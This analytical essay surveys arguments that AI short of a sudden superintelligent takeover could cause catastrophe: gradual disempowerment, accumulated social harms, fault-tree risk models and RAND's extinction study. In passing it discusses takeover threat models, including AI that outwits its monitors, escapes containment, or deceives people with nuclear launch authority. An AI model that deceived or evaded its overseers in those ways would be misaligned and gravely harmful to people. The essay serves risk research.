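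The first companies to replace staff with AI make more money, so their competitors follow. Workers lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce, because companies make what people with money will buy. Directors keep their jobs for longer but gradually stop making the decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines boards that go against their AI's advice and see the share price plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. After this happened a few times, most boards would stop objecting.

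People have so far produced nearly all culture, and customs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out. If AI produces most writing, films and conversation, and the economy runs without people, such customs could survive. Media companies could use AI to make ever more addictive content, which might start as entertainment and end up changing how people vote. An ideology that calls on people to make way for AI could spread without making the countries that adopted it any less productive.

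Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, and each of these groups can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces them, a government no longer has to worry that they will refuse. Politicians might still sign the laws, but AI would draft and carry them out, and officials might not understand the AI systems well enough to change what those systems do.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one of these areas to cause losses in the others. Rich AI companies could pay for lobbying and for media that favour more automation. A public that admired AI might allow AI systems to own property, which would give them income to spend on gaining more influence. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why the same links would not protect people, who start with nearly all the money, votes and cultural influence. One answer is that people's position in all three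 areas depends partly on the need for human labour, so replacing that labour with AI would weaken their position in all three at once. This explains how the links could fail to protect people, but not how quickly losses would spread.

### A government that no longer needs wages

Suppose a country earns $1 trillion a year and its government taxes wages and profits at 30%. AI then triples national income, while total wages fall by three-quarters.

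| | Before AI ($ billion) | After AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax on profits | 120 | 855 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

At this point everyone could be better off. Take-home pay has fallen by $315 billion, but tax revenue has risen by $600 billion. The government could replace all the lost pay and still have nearly twice its old budget for everything else.

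The government now loses much less money when it treats people badly. If it neglects schools and hospitals, and wages fall by 10% because workers are less productive, it loses half of one percent of its revenue. Before AI, it would have lost at least 6%. A general strike, which used to stop the economy, would hardly slow it. AI companies provide nearly all the revenue and can threaten to move abroad. If they demand a tax cut and the government wants to pay for it by cutting support for citizens, citizens have little besides their votes to stop it.

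Countries that live on oil are the closest existing comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of states that have lost their incentive to look after their people. It adds that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, and the early years of gradual disempowerment may look more like that. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Oil money seems to make governments less dependent on their people, but not always unaccountable to them. AI could reduce that dependence further, since it might also replace the soldiers and officials that even an oil state needs.

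The same paper proposes that governments tax AI before they lose interest in their citizens. The tax would be charged per token, the small unit of text that language models process. It could pay people's living costs but would not restore their bargaining power, because it would make the government depend even more on AI for revenue.

### How capable AI would have to be

The full version of the argument assumes that AI outcompetes people at nearly everything institutions need. If a few essential tasks still required people, pay for those tasks could rise sharply and the people doing them could strike. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) compares economic models of who holds control once AI can do most work. Control shifts less drastically in the models where people and AI work together. Policy also affects the outcome by influencing whether companies use AI to help workers or to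 replace them.

Most people could lose their influence even if AI remained worse than humans at some tasks. If 5% of the population held the last essential jobs, those workers would have bargaining power and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Some jobs also give people more power than others. A ruler with robot soldiers and police would have much less reason to fear a mutiny, even if the country still needed human plumbers. Labour-market data so far show nothing close to this degree of replacement.

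The level of ability required of AI might also fall over time. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a cycle in which institutions delegate work to AI because people are slower, people lose the skills they no longer use, and resistance becomes harder. An AI system would not have to outperform today's best officials if their successors had never done the job without it.

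Competition could prevent people from taking back work they have given to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that companies need AI to keep up with competitors that use it, and that eventually nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. Armies face the same problem, since a force without AI would lose to one that had it. This could happen once AI is good enough that constant human supervision is a serious disadvantage.

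*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people being unable to afford basic needs. The last step doesn't follow if people have another source of income. The paper therefore places much of the expected protection late in the chain, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

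### Would honest AI advisers warn people in time?

Davidson thinks the argument is much weaker if AI is truthful and does what its users want. The people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask where their current course would lead, and their AI would tell them they were about to lose power. There are perhaps dozens of these leaders, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. In what he called very rough notes, Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

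Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that it matters whom the AI serves. The head of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, human officials may end up approving decisions they don't really make. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first case would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. For Kulveit's argument to hold, they would have to be no longer able to do so without losing office or falling behind a rival.

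Another co-author of the paper suggested that leaders might understand the warning and still accept the outcome. A ruler could take a deal that offers a hundred years of wealth and power before the AI takes over. Rulers who refused would have to compete with those who accepted. Even if they all wanted an agreement, they might not settle on how to divide the benefits. Another reply was that leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones, so they might do the same with AI.

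Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, so companies would stop selling models that are frank about awkward subjects. Countries might be unable to trust each other's AI, because a proper inspection would expose secrets and nobody could vouch for the AI doing the inspecting. He found this case more convincing than he had expected. But he still thought that AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, that this honesty might carry over to other subjects, and that employees of AI companies would want honest models for themselves.

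Honest advisers would probably be better at protecting an individual's interests than at stopping a race. A shareholder who takes good advice benefits even if other shareholders ignore theirs. But if only half the leading countries slow down on their advisers' recommendation, the race continues.

Davidson also expects AI to fix its own remaining flaws. Millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while gradual disempowerment was under way. If they were reasonably faithful at first, they should become more so. This objection is strong if superintelligence exists, but weaker if AI can replace most office workers and soldiers while still being poor at research whose results are hard to check. People might then lose their bargaining power before AI could help with alignment.

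### Could owners and voters keep control?

Davidson points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems own nothing unless the law allows it. Competition wouldn't force people to hand over ownership, since someone can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it. On this view, people would stay much richer than AI, but a small fraction of people would have most of the money.

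Kulveit answered that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and that investors may not know what to buy while technology transforms the economy. He also thought that owners might keep legal title without real control. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. That history is better evidence for a takeover backed by force than for a gradual, peaceful loss of power.

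Replying on Kulveit's behalf, a co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that such limits favour the people who are allowed to invest, not AI. The co-author's better argument was that workers who lose their savings can go on earning, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in the pensioners' position.

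Voters have formal power that does not depend on wealth, but they can keep that power and still lose real influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In Critch's story, though, some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments find they can't do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

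Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios underestimate the public. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in the account of accumulative risk, describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back, so the process could branch, stall or reverse. If this is right, a steady loss of human power is less likely, but the future still isn't safe, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

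Davidson also argues that a gradual process may not need much attention now, because people can study it and respond as it happens. But the tax example suggests that people could wait too long. Voters have the most power while the government still needs them, but living standards may be rising then and the danger may be hard to see. By the time the harm is obvious, strikes and tax revolts may no longer work.

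### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

People often delegate decisions without losing control, because they can take back the power to decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic way ever to restore it. Low influence at one moment meets only the first condition. Much of the evidence for gradual disempowerment, including the comparison with oil states, also bears only on the first condition, since unaccountable governments do sometimes fall.

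If both conditions held, people might still live well, or they might die out. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is possible because human life takes a lot of land, energy and other resources, which an economy that didn't serve people's interests could use for something else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome if nothing more dramatic happens first, even if AI obeys its users. He doubts that people would survive it for long. Davidson finds extinction less plausible than a wasted future, because people would have strong reasons to cooperate once their lives were at stake.

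Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argued that a peaceful loss of power could be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But aristocrats and their children could take jobs in the new economy, whereas people might have no role in one run by AI. Davidson likewise thinks that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

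Whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what replaces human control. 80,000 Hours describes a possible utopia in which benevolent AI manages society and people flourish. It also describes futures in which AI systems with no conscious experience replace people, or digital agents compete so fiercely that little of value survives. The utopia would be a catastrophe only to someone who values self-government for its own sake, while the other two futures would be catastrophes on most views.

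### Which of these stories need superintelligence

The stories differ in how capable the AI must be and in whether it needs goals that nobody gave it.

| Story | What AI must be able to do | Unintended goals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals | Pursue targets, and eventually persuade, better than people can | No, badly chosen targets are enough |
| Influence-seeking systems | Outwit the people and software that check it | Yes |
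| Production web | Run companies and factories more cheaply than people | Probably |
| Gradual disempowerment of most people | Replace most workers, soldiers and officials | No |
| Gradual disempowerment of everyone | Outperform leaders and investors as well | Disputed |

None of the stories in the table requires a single superintelligent system. The production web and the disempowerment of most people require only AI that does most jobs more cheaply than people, along with capable robots. The influence-seeking systems have to be cleverer than whatever is checking them, which is a higher standard, especially if the checkers are also AI.

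Disempowering everyone permanently is harder. As long as people were better than AI at something important, such as long-term strategy, they would have some chance of regaining control. A permanent loss probably requires AI systems that together outperform people at nearly everything, which is close to superintelligence even if no single system is superintelligent. Some writers conclude that every route ends in superintelligence, but in a gradual loss of control it could arrive after people had already given up most of their power. A small group might also rely on force instead of superior intelligence, using a large, obedient robot army to keep everyone else powerless indefinitely with AI no cleverer than a competent officer.

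## The argument that smaller harms could add up to collapse

In gradual disempowerment, the economy and the state keep functioning but no longer need people. AI could also cause both to break down. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a sudden takeover, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Many different AI systems could contribute to the damage, and none would need its own goals.

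Writers on AI usually separate existential risks from harms they call social or ethical, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and mass surveillance, by asking how many people a harm affects and whether those people can recover. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, said in an interview that his worries differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation overlooks how social harms can combine, and compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are each minor but together change the climate. But emissions add up because they are all the same kind of thing, and since disinformation and unemployment are different kinds of harm, Kasirzadeh has to explain how such harms make one another worse.

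### How a small shock could do great damage

The explanation comes from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a whole affect one another. It starts with a disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model, that causes errors in other systems that use the model's output. The problem grows as those systems build on the errors, or as the effects circle back and worsen the original fault. Past a certain threshold, a modest shock is enough to change the whole system rapidly.

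A power grid is a simple example. Suppose ten lines can each carry 10 units of electricity. If each carries 8.5 units and one line fails, the other nine take over its load and carry about 9.4 each, and nobody loses power. If each carries 9.5 units, the same failure pushes the others to about 10.6, and they all fail. The grid can survive the loss of one line only if each line carries no more than 9 units. An operator who slowly raised the load to save money would see no harm until one ordinary fault blacked out the region.

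Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI does to society what the operator does to the grid. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work, and the gains go mostly to people who already have the money to adapt. Automated trading spreads shocks through financial markets. In politics, governments use AI to watch their citizens, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Kasirzadeh gives the least detail on the military, where adopting AI affects both what technology states develop and the balance of power between them. Trouble in any of the three areas can spread to the others, as when a recession brings a more aggressive government to power.

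AI could also make society fragile by making it uniform. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the systemic environmental risks of AI, quotes a specialist in food and water security who warned that relying too much on any one technique reduces resilience. If farmers in many countries took advice from the same few AI models, one mistake could damage all their harvests in the same year.

Cascades of this kind happen in power grids and financial markets, which have loads and debts that people can measure. It is much less clear that a whole society has a breaking point in the same sense.

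### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. The acronym MISTER stands for the harms that have built up by then: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In one hypothetical future, AI systems produce so much personalised propaganda and so many fake videos that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hijack networks of household devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies spy on their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling are routine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs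 that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

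The hypothesis is that a fragile world could collapse after a modest shock, but the trigger in this scenario, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even in a healthy world. The scenario would illustrate the hypothesis better if it began with a shock that the world of 2025 could have absorbed easily.

Most of the separate harms have some basis in evidence. The later steps have much less.

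| Step | Existing evidence | What the scenario adds |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Convincing fake videos exist | Public debate nearly stops working |
| Insecurity | Researchers at a drug company explored using AI to design compounds like the nerve agent VX | Laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens |
| Surveillance and trust | Phone-hacking of opposition politicians in Greece; self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe | Surveillance nearly everywhere |
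| Economy | Automated trading can produce sudden crashes | Nearly 40% of jobs gone, with few new ones |
| Rights | Racial bias in an algorithm used in health care | Routine discriminatory profiling on a huge scale |
| Trigger | Local faults have blacked out large regions | One attack disables grids on three continents |
| Collapse | No example of a permanent global collapse | Wars spread and recovery may fail |

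The links between the harms are also mostly assumed. Discriminatory profiling, for instance, is a serious wrong, but it isn't obvious how it would make a blackout harder to repair, though presumably people who expect unfair treatment are less willing to follow officials' instructions in an emergency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard, which requires separate evidence for the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance of recovery. By that standard, the MISTER scenario shows that the accumulative path is coherent, but not that it is likely.

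### Why would the collapse be permanent?

The power-grid example explains how a collapse could be sudden. It doesn't explain how one could be permanent, because engineers can repair the lines.

Earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that the world is now far more tightly connected. COVID-19, for example, began as a health crisis in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. These connections explain why a collapse would spread, but not why it would last. COVID-19 is a poor example of lasting damage, since world output fell in 2020 but had passed its earlier level by the end of 2021.

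A better version of the reply is that a global collapse would leave nobody outside to help. Germany and Japan rebuilt after 1945 partly with aid and trade from countries whose economies still worked. If AI had run farms and power stations for a generation, few survivors might know how to run them without it. But the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, and the survivors kept farming and trading without rescue from abroad. The population eventually recovered, though it took many generations.

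Recovery might also depend on what natural resources were left. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover. In most of its scenarios, how fast a civilisation used up its resources had one of the largest effects on the results, while the share of technology that survived a collapse had almost none. Losing AI-run infrastructure may therefore matter less than losing easily mined fuel and metals. But the results of such a model depend heavily on its assumptions about recovery, and the MISTER scenario involves no shortage of resources.

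History can't settle whether smaller harms could add up to collapse, because no one would survive to record a collapse that ended everything. Jedlička generally expects societies to correct themselves, but also warns against this survivorship bias and thinks an AI smarter than people could disrupt society in ways earlier technologies never did.

Irreversible collapse is a demanding standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it as a permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, and a restored civilisation need not look like today's. A collapse that left scattered farmers able to rebuild in a thousand years would not qualify. An irreversible collapse would probably need a lasting cause, such as a nuclear winter that kills nearly everyone, a pathogen that keeps returning or a regime nobody can remove. Accumulated smaller harms would explain why people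 failed to prevent such a disaster, but the disaster itself would make the collapse permanent.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that isn't existential. This version is much easier to defend. Months without electricity on three continents could plausibly kill more than ten million people, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within fifty years. If deaths on that scale count as a catastrophe, accumulated harm is a reasonable candidate for a path to one without superintelligence, but the case that it could cause extinction or permanent collapse is still incomplete.

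### AI as one cause among several

The scenario's world of 2040 has many problems besides AI. Its rival trading blocs, unequal wealth and resistance to taxes all have older causes, so it may seem wrong to call the result an AI catastrophe.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) avoids this difficulty by making a weaker claim. It uses Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that might not destroy humanity's potential by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might push them to use nuclear weapons or build more destructive ones. The paper argues that AI well short of human-level general intelligence can also be a risk factor, mainly by changing who has power and what people believe.

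In this argument, AI could contribute to collapse in several ways. An AI arms race could increase tension between two nuclear states and make a first strike more likely. It could also encourage states to develop biological weapons, and the treaty banning them had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Social media companies use AI to decide what people see, and false claims about vaccines spread widely on their sites during the COVID-19 pandemic. Similar claims in a deadlier pandemic could lead to far more deaths. Polarised parliaments may fail to pass laws against any of these dangers. AI affects the risks from asteroids and volcanoes only by distracting people or weakening their response.

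Besides being dangerous in other ways, accumulated damage could make the standard scenario, a sudden AI takeover, more likely, because a company or state that feels it is in a race may neglect safety while building much more capable AI.

Treating AI as a risk factor is a sensible way to assign blame. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century was 10% without AI and 12% with an AI arms race. AI would account for a sixth of the total risk, although nobody could say for certain whether it had caused any particular war. The extra two percentage points matter to someone deciding what to do about AI, whether or not anyone calls the war an AI catastrophe.

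Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify causes but don't measure them or estimate that difference. They also deliberately leave out most of the benefits of AI. AI helps defenders detect computer intrusions, for instance, as well as helping attackers. Their argument therefore supports the claim that today's kinds of AI can contribute to an existential catastrophe, but not the claim that AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

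The accumulative hypothesis makes a stronger claim than the risk-factor version, because it treats the build-up of damage as a danger in itself and not just as something that makes other dangers worse. The risk-factor version needs fewer assumptions, since nuclear weapons and pandemics already exist and its supporters don't have to show that society as a whole has a breaking point.

### What a pause in AI progress would not prevent

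The difference between sudden and accumulated harm affects estimates of humanity's chances. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise fails, and the paper describes four ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough.
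- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a reason.

Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. To estimate its probability, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each of the four protections fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance of working, the probability of destruction is about 66%.

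In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) objects that this calculation treats a technical plateau as safe. A plateau might prevent a takeover by extremely powerful AI, but the weaker systems already built into banks, armies and governments would remain. They would also remain under a ban that applied only to more powerful AI.

The effect on the total could be large. With the 50% figures, there is a 50% chance that the science stalls and a further 25% chance that a ban succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that accumulated damage from weaker AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity in either case. That adds 3.75 percentage points and raises the total from 6.25% to 10%.

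In a published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said that their model can include slow risks because it covers such a long period. If fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to do so, so no technical plateau had occurred in their sense. This makes the model consistent, but its remaining protections, alignment and oversight, don't fit slow risks. They deal with AI that has a reason to destroy humanity, and a collapse caused by fake news, job losses and insecure software involves no such AI.

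They also conceded that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of a race to build AI, even if neither ever built powerful AI, and that their paper had not tried to list every way humanity could fail to survive.

Vredenburgh's second objection is that accumulated damage may give governments no warning. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious AI accident might frighten governments into a ban, as nuclear accidents turned many people against nuclear power. By contrast, banks spent decades before the financial crisis reducing the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile.

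Even a cautious regulator might allow the damage to build up. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should reject policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, but the principle leaves open whether to judge policies one at a time or together. If a thousand uses of AI each carried an independent 0.01% chance of causing a collapse, each use would look acceptable, especially if it improved hospitals or public services. Together they would carry a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the total risk, given how they have handled climate change.

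### Could anyone find the threshold?

People would need some idea of where the threshold is to know when to stop adding load. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that so many interacting harms would be impossible to track, and replies that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring could reveal dangerous combinations. This is a good reason to develop measurements, but the paper doesn't supply any. It leaves to later work what the threshold is, which warning signs to use, and how different feedback loops interact.

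Vredenburgh points to the stress tests that central banks have used since the financial crisis to work out whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Society has no single reserve like a bank's cash, but people could test parts of society, for example by measuring how long a region takes to restore power after a fault, or checking whether a hospital can treat patients with its AI systems switched off. Some ecosystems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, so a steady increase in recovery times might be a warning. The accumulative hypothesis would gain support if those times grew as AI use spread, and lose some if they shrank.

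Without such measurements, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. A series of AI accidents would fit it because the harms would be accumulating, but so would a quiet decade, because fragility can stay hidden. A recovery would also fit, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. The definition is also loose enough to cover quite different scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* adopts it almost word for word, but the accompanying flowchart of job losses has no obvious triggering event.

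The hypothesis rules out a society that repairs itself faster than AI damages it, and Jedlička gives reasons to take that possibility seriously. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither revolt stopped the machines for long, but both are evidence that people resist when technology ruins them. Today's campaigners may be better at organising. They include skilled professionals, such as the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The European Union also has stronger social protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies, so harms that accumulate in one place may not accumulate in another. That would make it more likely that some countries could still help the rest.

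Resistance can also do damage, for example by leading governments to increase surveillance. Whether repair keeps up with damage probably depends on the harm. A company can fix an insecure device in a week, but a country that has stopped trusting its elections may need a generation to trust them again.

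## Risk analyses of AI-assisted weapons, war and seizures of power

Attacks and coups are deliberate, and even an accidental war involves people who decide to fire, whereas the accumulative hypothesis doesn't require anyone to intend the disaster. AI could make all three easier to start or harder to stop. They are easier to analyse than the slow weakening of a society, because analysts can list the steps that lead to the disaster and the safeguards that could prevent each step.

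### Fault trees

Engineers have long used fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top of the diagram, and its possible causes branch out below. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. If either pump can cool the reactor alone, cooling fails only when both fail, which has a probability of 1%. If the reactor needs both pumps, cooling fails when at least one fails, which has a probability of 19%.

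Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe in which a self-improving AI becomes superintelligent and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement can in fact produce superintelligence.
- People build an AI that can begin the process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
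- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals.

If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the probability of catastrophe is under 2%. At 90% each, it is 53%. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities of their own because they considered many of them highly uncertain. The conditions are probably also correlated, since hurried developers may neglect both containment and safe goals. Multiplying separate guesses without allowing for this would underestimate the risk.

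Whether a risk model joins two failures with "and" or "or" can matter as much as their probabilities. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail or if measures to contain the finished superintelligence fail. They then say that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off and nobody contains it, which requires both failures. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the first wording gives a combined probability of 75% and the second gives 25%.

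They also matched safeguards to particular parts of the tree. Review boards could stop risky projects before anyone builds the AI, and other AI systems could keep a superintelligence from gaining power afterwards. Enhancing human abilities would help mainly in a slow takeoff, because even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one.

The tree covers more than a sudden takeover, since it allows for slow takeoffs and for several superintelligences. But it leaves out every route to catastrophe that doesn't involve superintelligence. It also leaves out a peaceful loss of human control, because Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that this would not be a catastrophe in itself. They acknowledged that other AI scenarios might do great harm, and said the superintelligence scenario had received enough attention to deserve separate treatment.

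A fault tree for AI catastrophe would have an OR gate near the top, with a branch for each route. If, for illustration, the chances this century were 5% for sudden takeover, 3% for a lasting human takeover and 2% for an AI-assisted attack that kills millions, and the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 9.7%. If sudden takeover were the only plausible path, an analyst could delete every other branch without leaving out a risk worth worrying about.

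### From hazard to harm

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models risks as chains that run from a hazard through an event to a consequence. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the social and political order. Four of the six chains concern weapons, war or sudden takeover.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
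|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI that can help develop them | Someone uses such a weapon | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | AI that can attack computer systems | Someone carries out an attack | Failure of essential services, or conflict between states |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI makes weapons of its own | Human extinction |
| Geopolitical risk | Tension from a race to build AI | Almost any trigger | War |

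The chains help analysts decide where to put safeguards. Developers can reduce the risk of a biological attack by limiting what their systems help with, and governments can prepare for a pandemic in case an attack succeeds anyway. Power grid operators can strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and plan for failures. Nearly all the safeguards against a sudden takeover have to work before anyone finishes building the superintelligence. The safeguards against war mostly involve relations between states and have little to do with how companies develop AI. A ban on superintelligence would therefore do little about biological attacks, cyberattacks or war, except perhaps to make the race less tense.

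Each chain describes only one scenario, and Chin gives no probabilities. Some of the historical comparisons are far smaller than the catastrophes they are meant to illustrate; the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, killed five people. Chin relies on a work of fiction for the sudden takeover and compares it to the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government and began 17 years of dictatorship. The coup is better evidence for human takeover, because people carried it out without AI.

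### Catastrophes that leave a way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides existential risk into outcomes that pass through a civilisation-scale catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and outcomes that do not, such as permanent disempowerment in a prosperous society. The total can be written as:

P(existential) = c × (1 − q) + (1 − c) × d

Here c is the chance that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If that happens, q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. If it doesn't, d is the chance that humanity suffers one of these outcomes anyway.

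The paper provides no estimates, but made-up numbers help to explain the formula. If c is 10%, q is 95% and d is 1%, catastrophes contribute 0.5 percentage points of existential risk and quieter routes contribute 0.9, so most of the existential risk comes from futures without a great disaster. Food stores and shelters could raise q, but they would not reduce d.

The first group includes war and pandemics, and the second would include a bloodless coup that led to a permanent worldwide dictatorship. According to the paper, people can also lose control of AI that is not better than them at everything, if it is widespread enough or connected to important enough decisions.

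### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether it would want to.

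RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team could not rule out extinction through pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would try to keep the disease out, so to cause extinction, an AI would also have to find and kill the people in them.

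Deliberately overheating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but a large enough release of much stronger greenhouse gases might not. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat", although the RAND team could not say how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

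In each case the AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last requirement is hard to meet today, because a collapsing society would soon stop supplying data centres with electricity and spare parts. Vermeer still thought it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

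*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND's full report is less reassuring than the short commentary on it. The report discusses three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, and its authors considered two of them serious risks. In one, AI deceives people with the authority to launch, and in the other it gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems. The authors did not call these risks existential because they expected humanity to survive a nuclear winter. Both would still be paths to catastrophe under a definition that includes ten million deaths.

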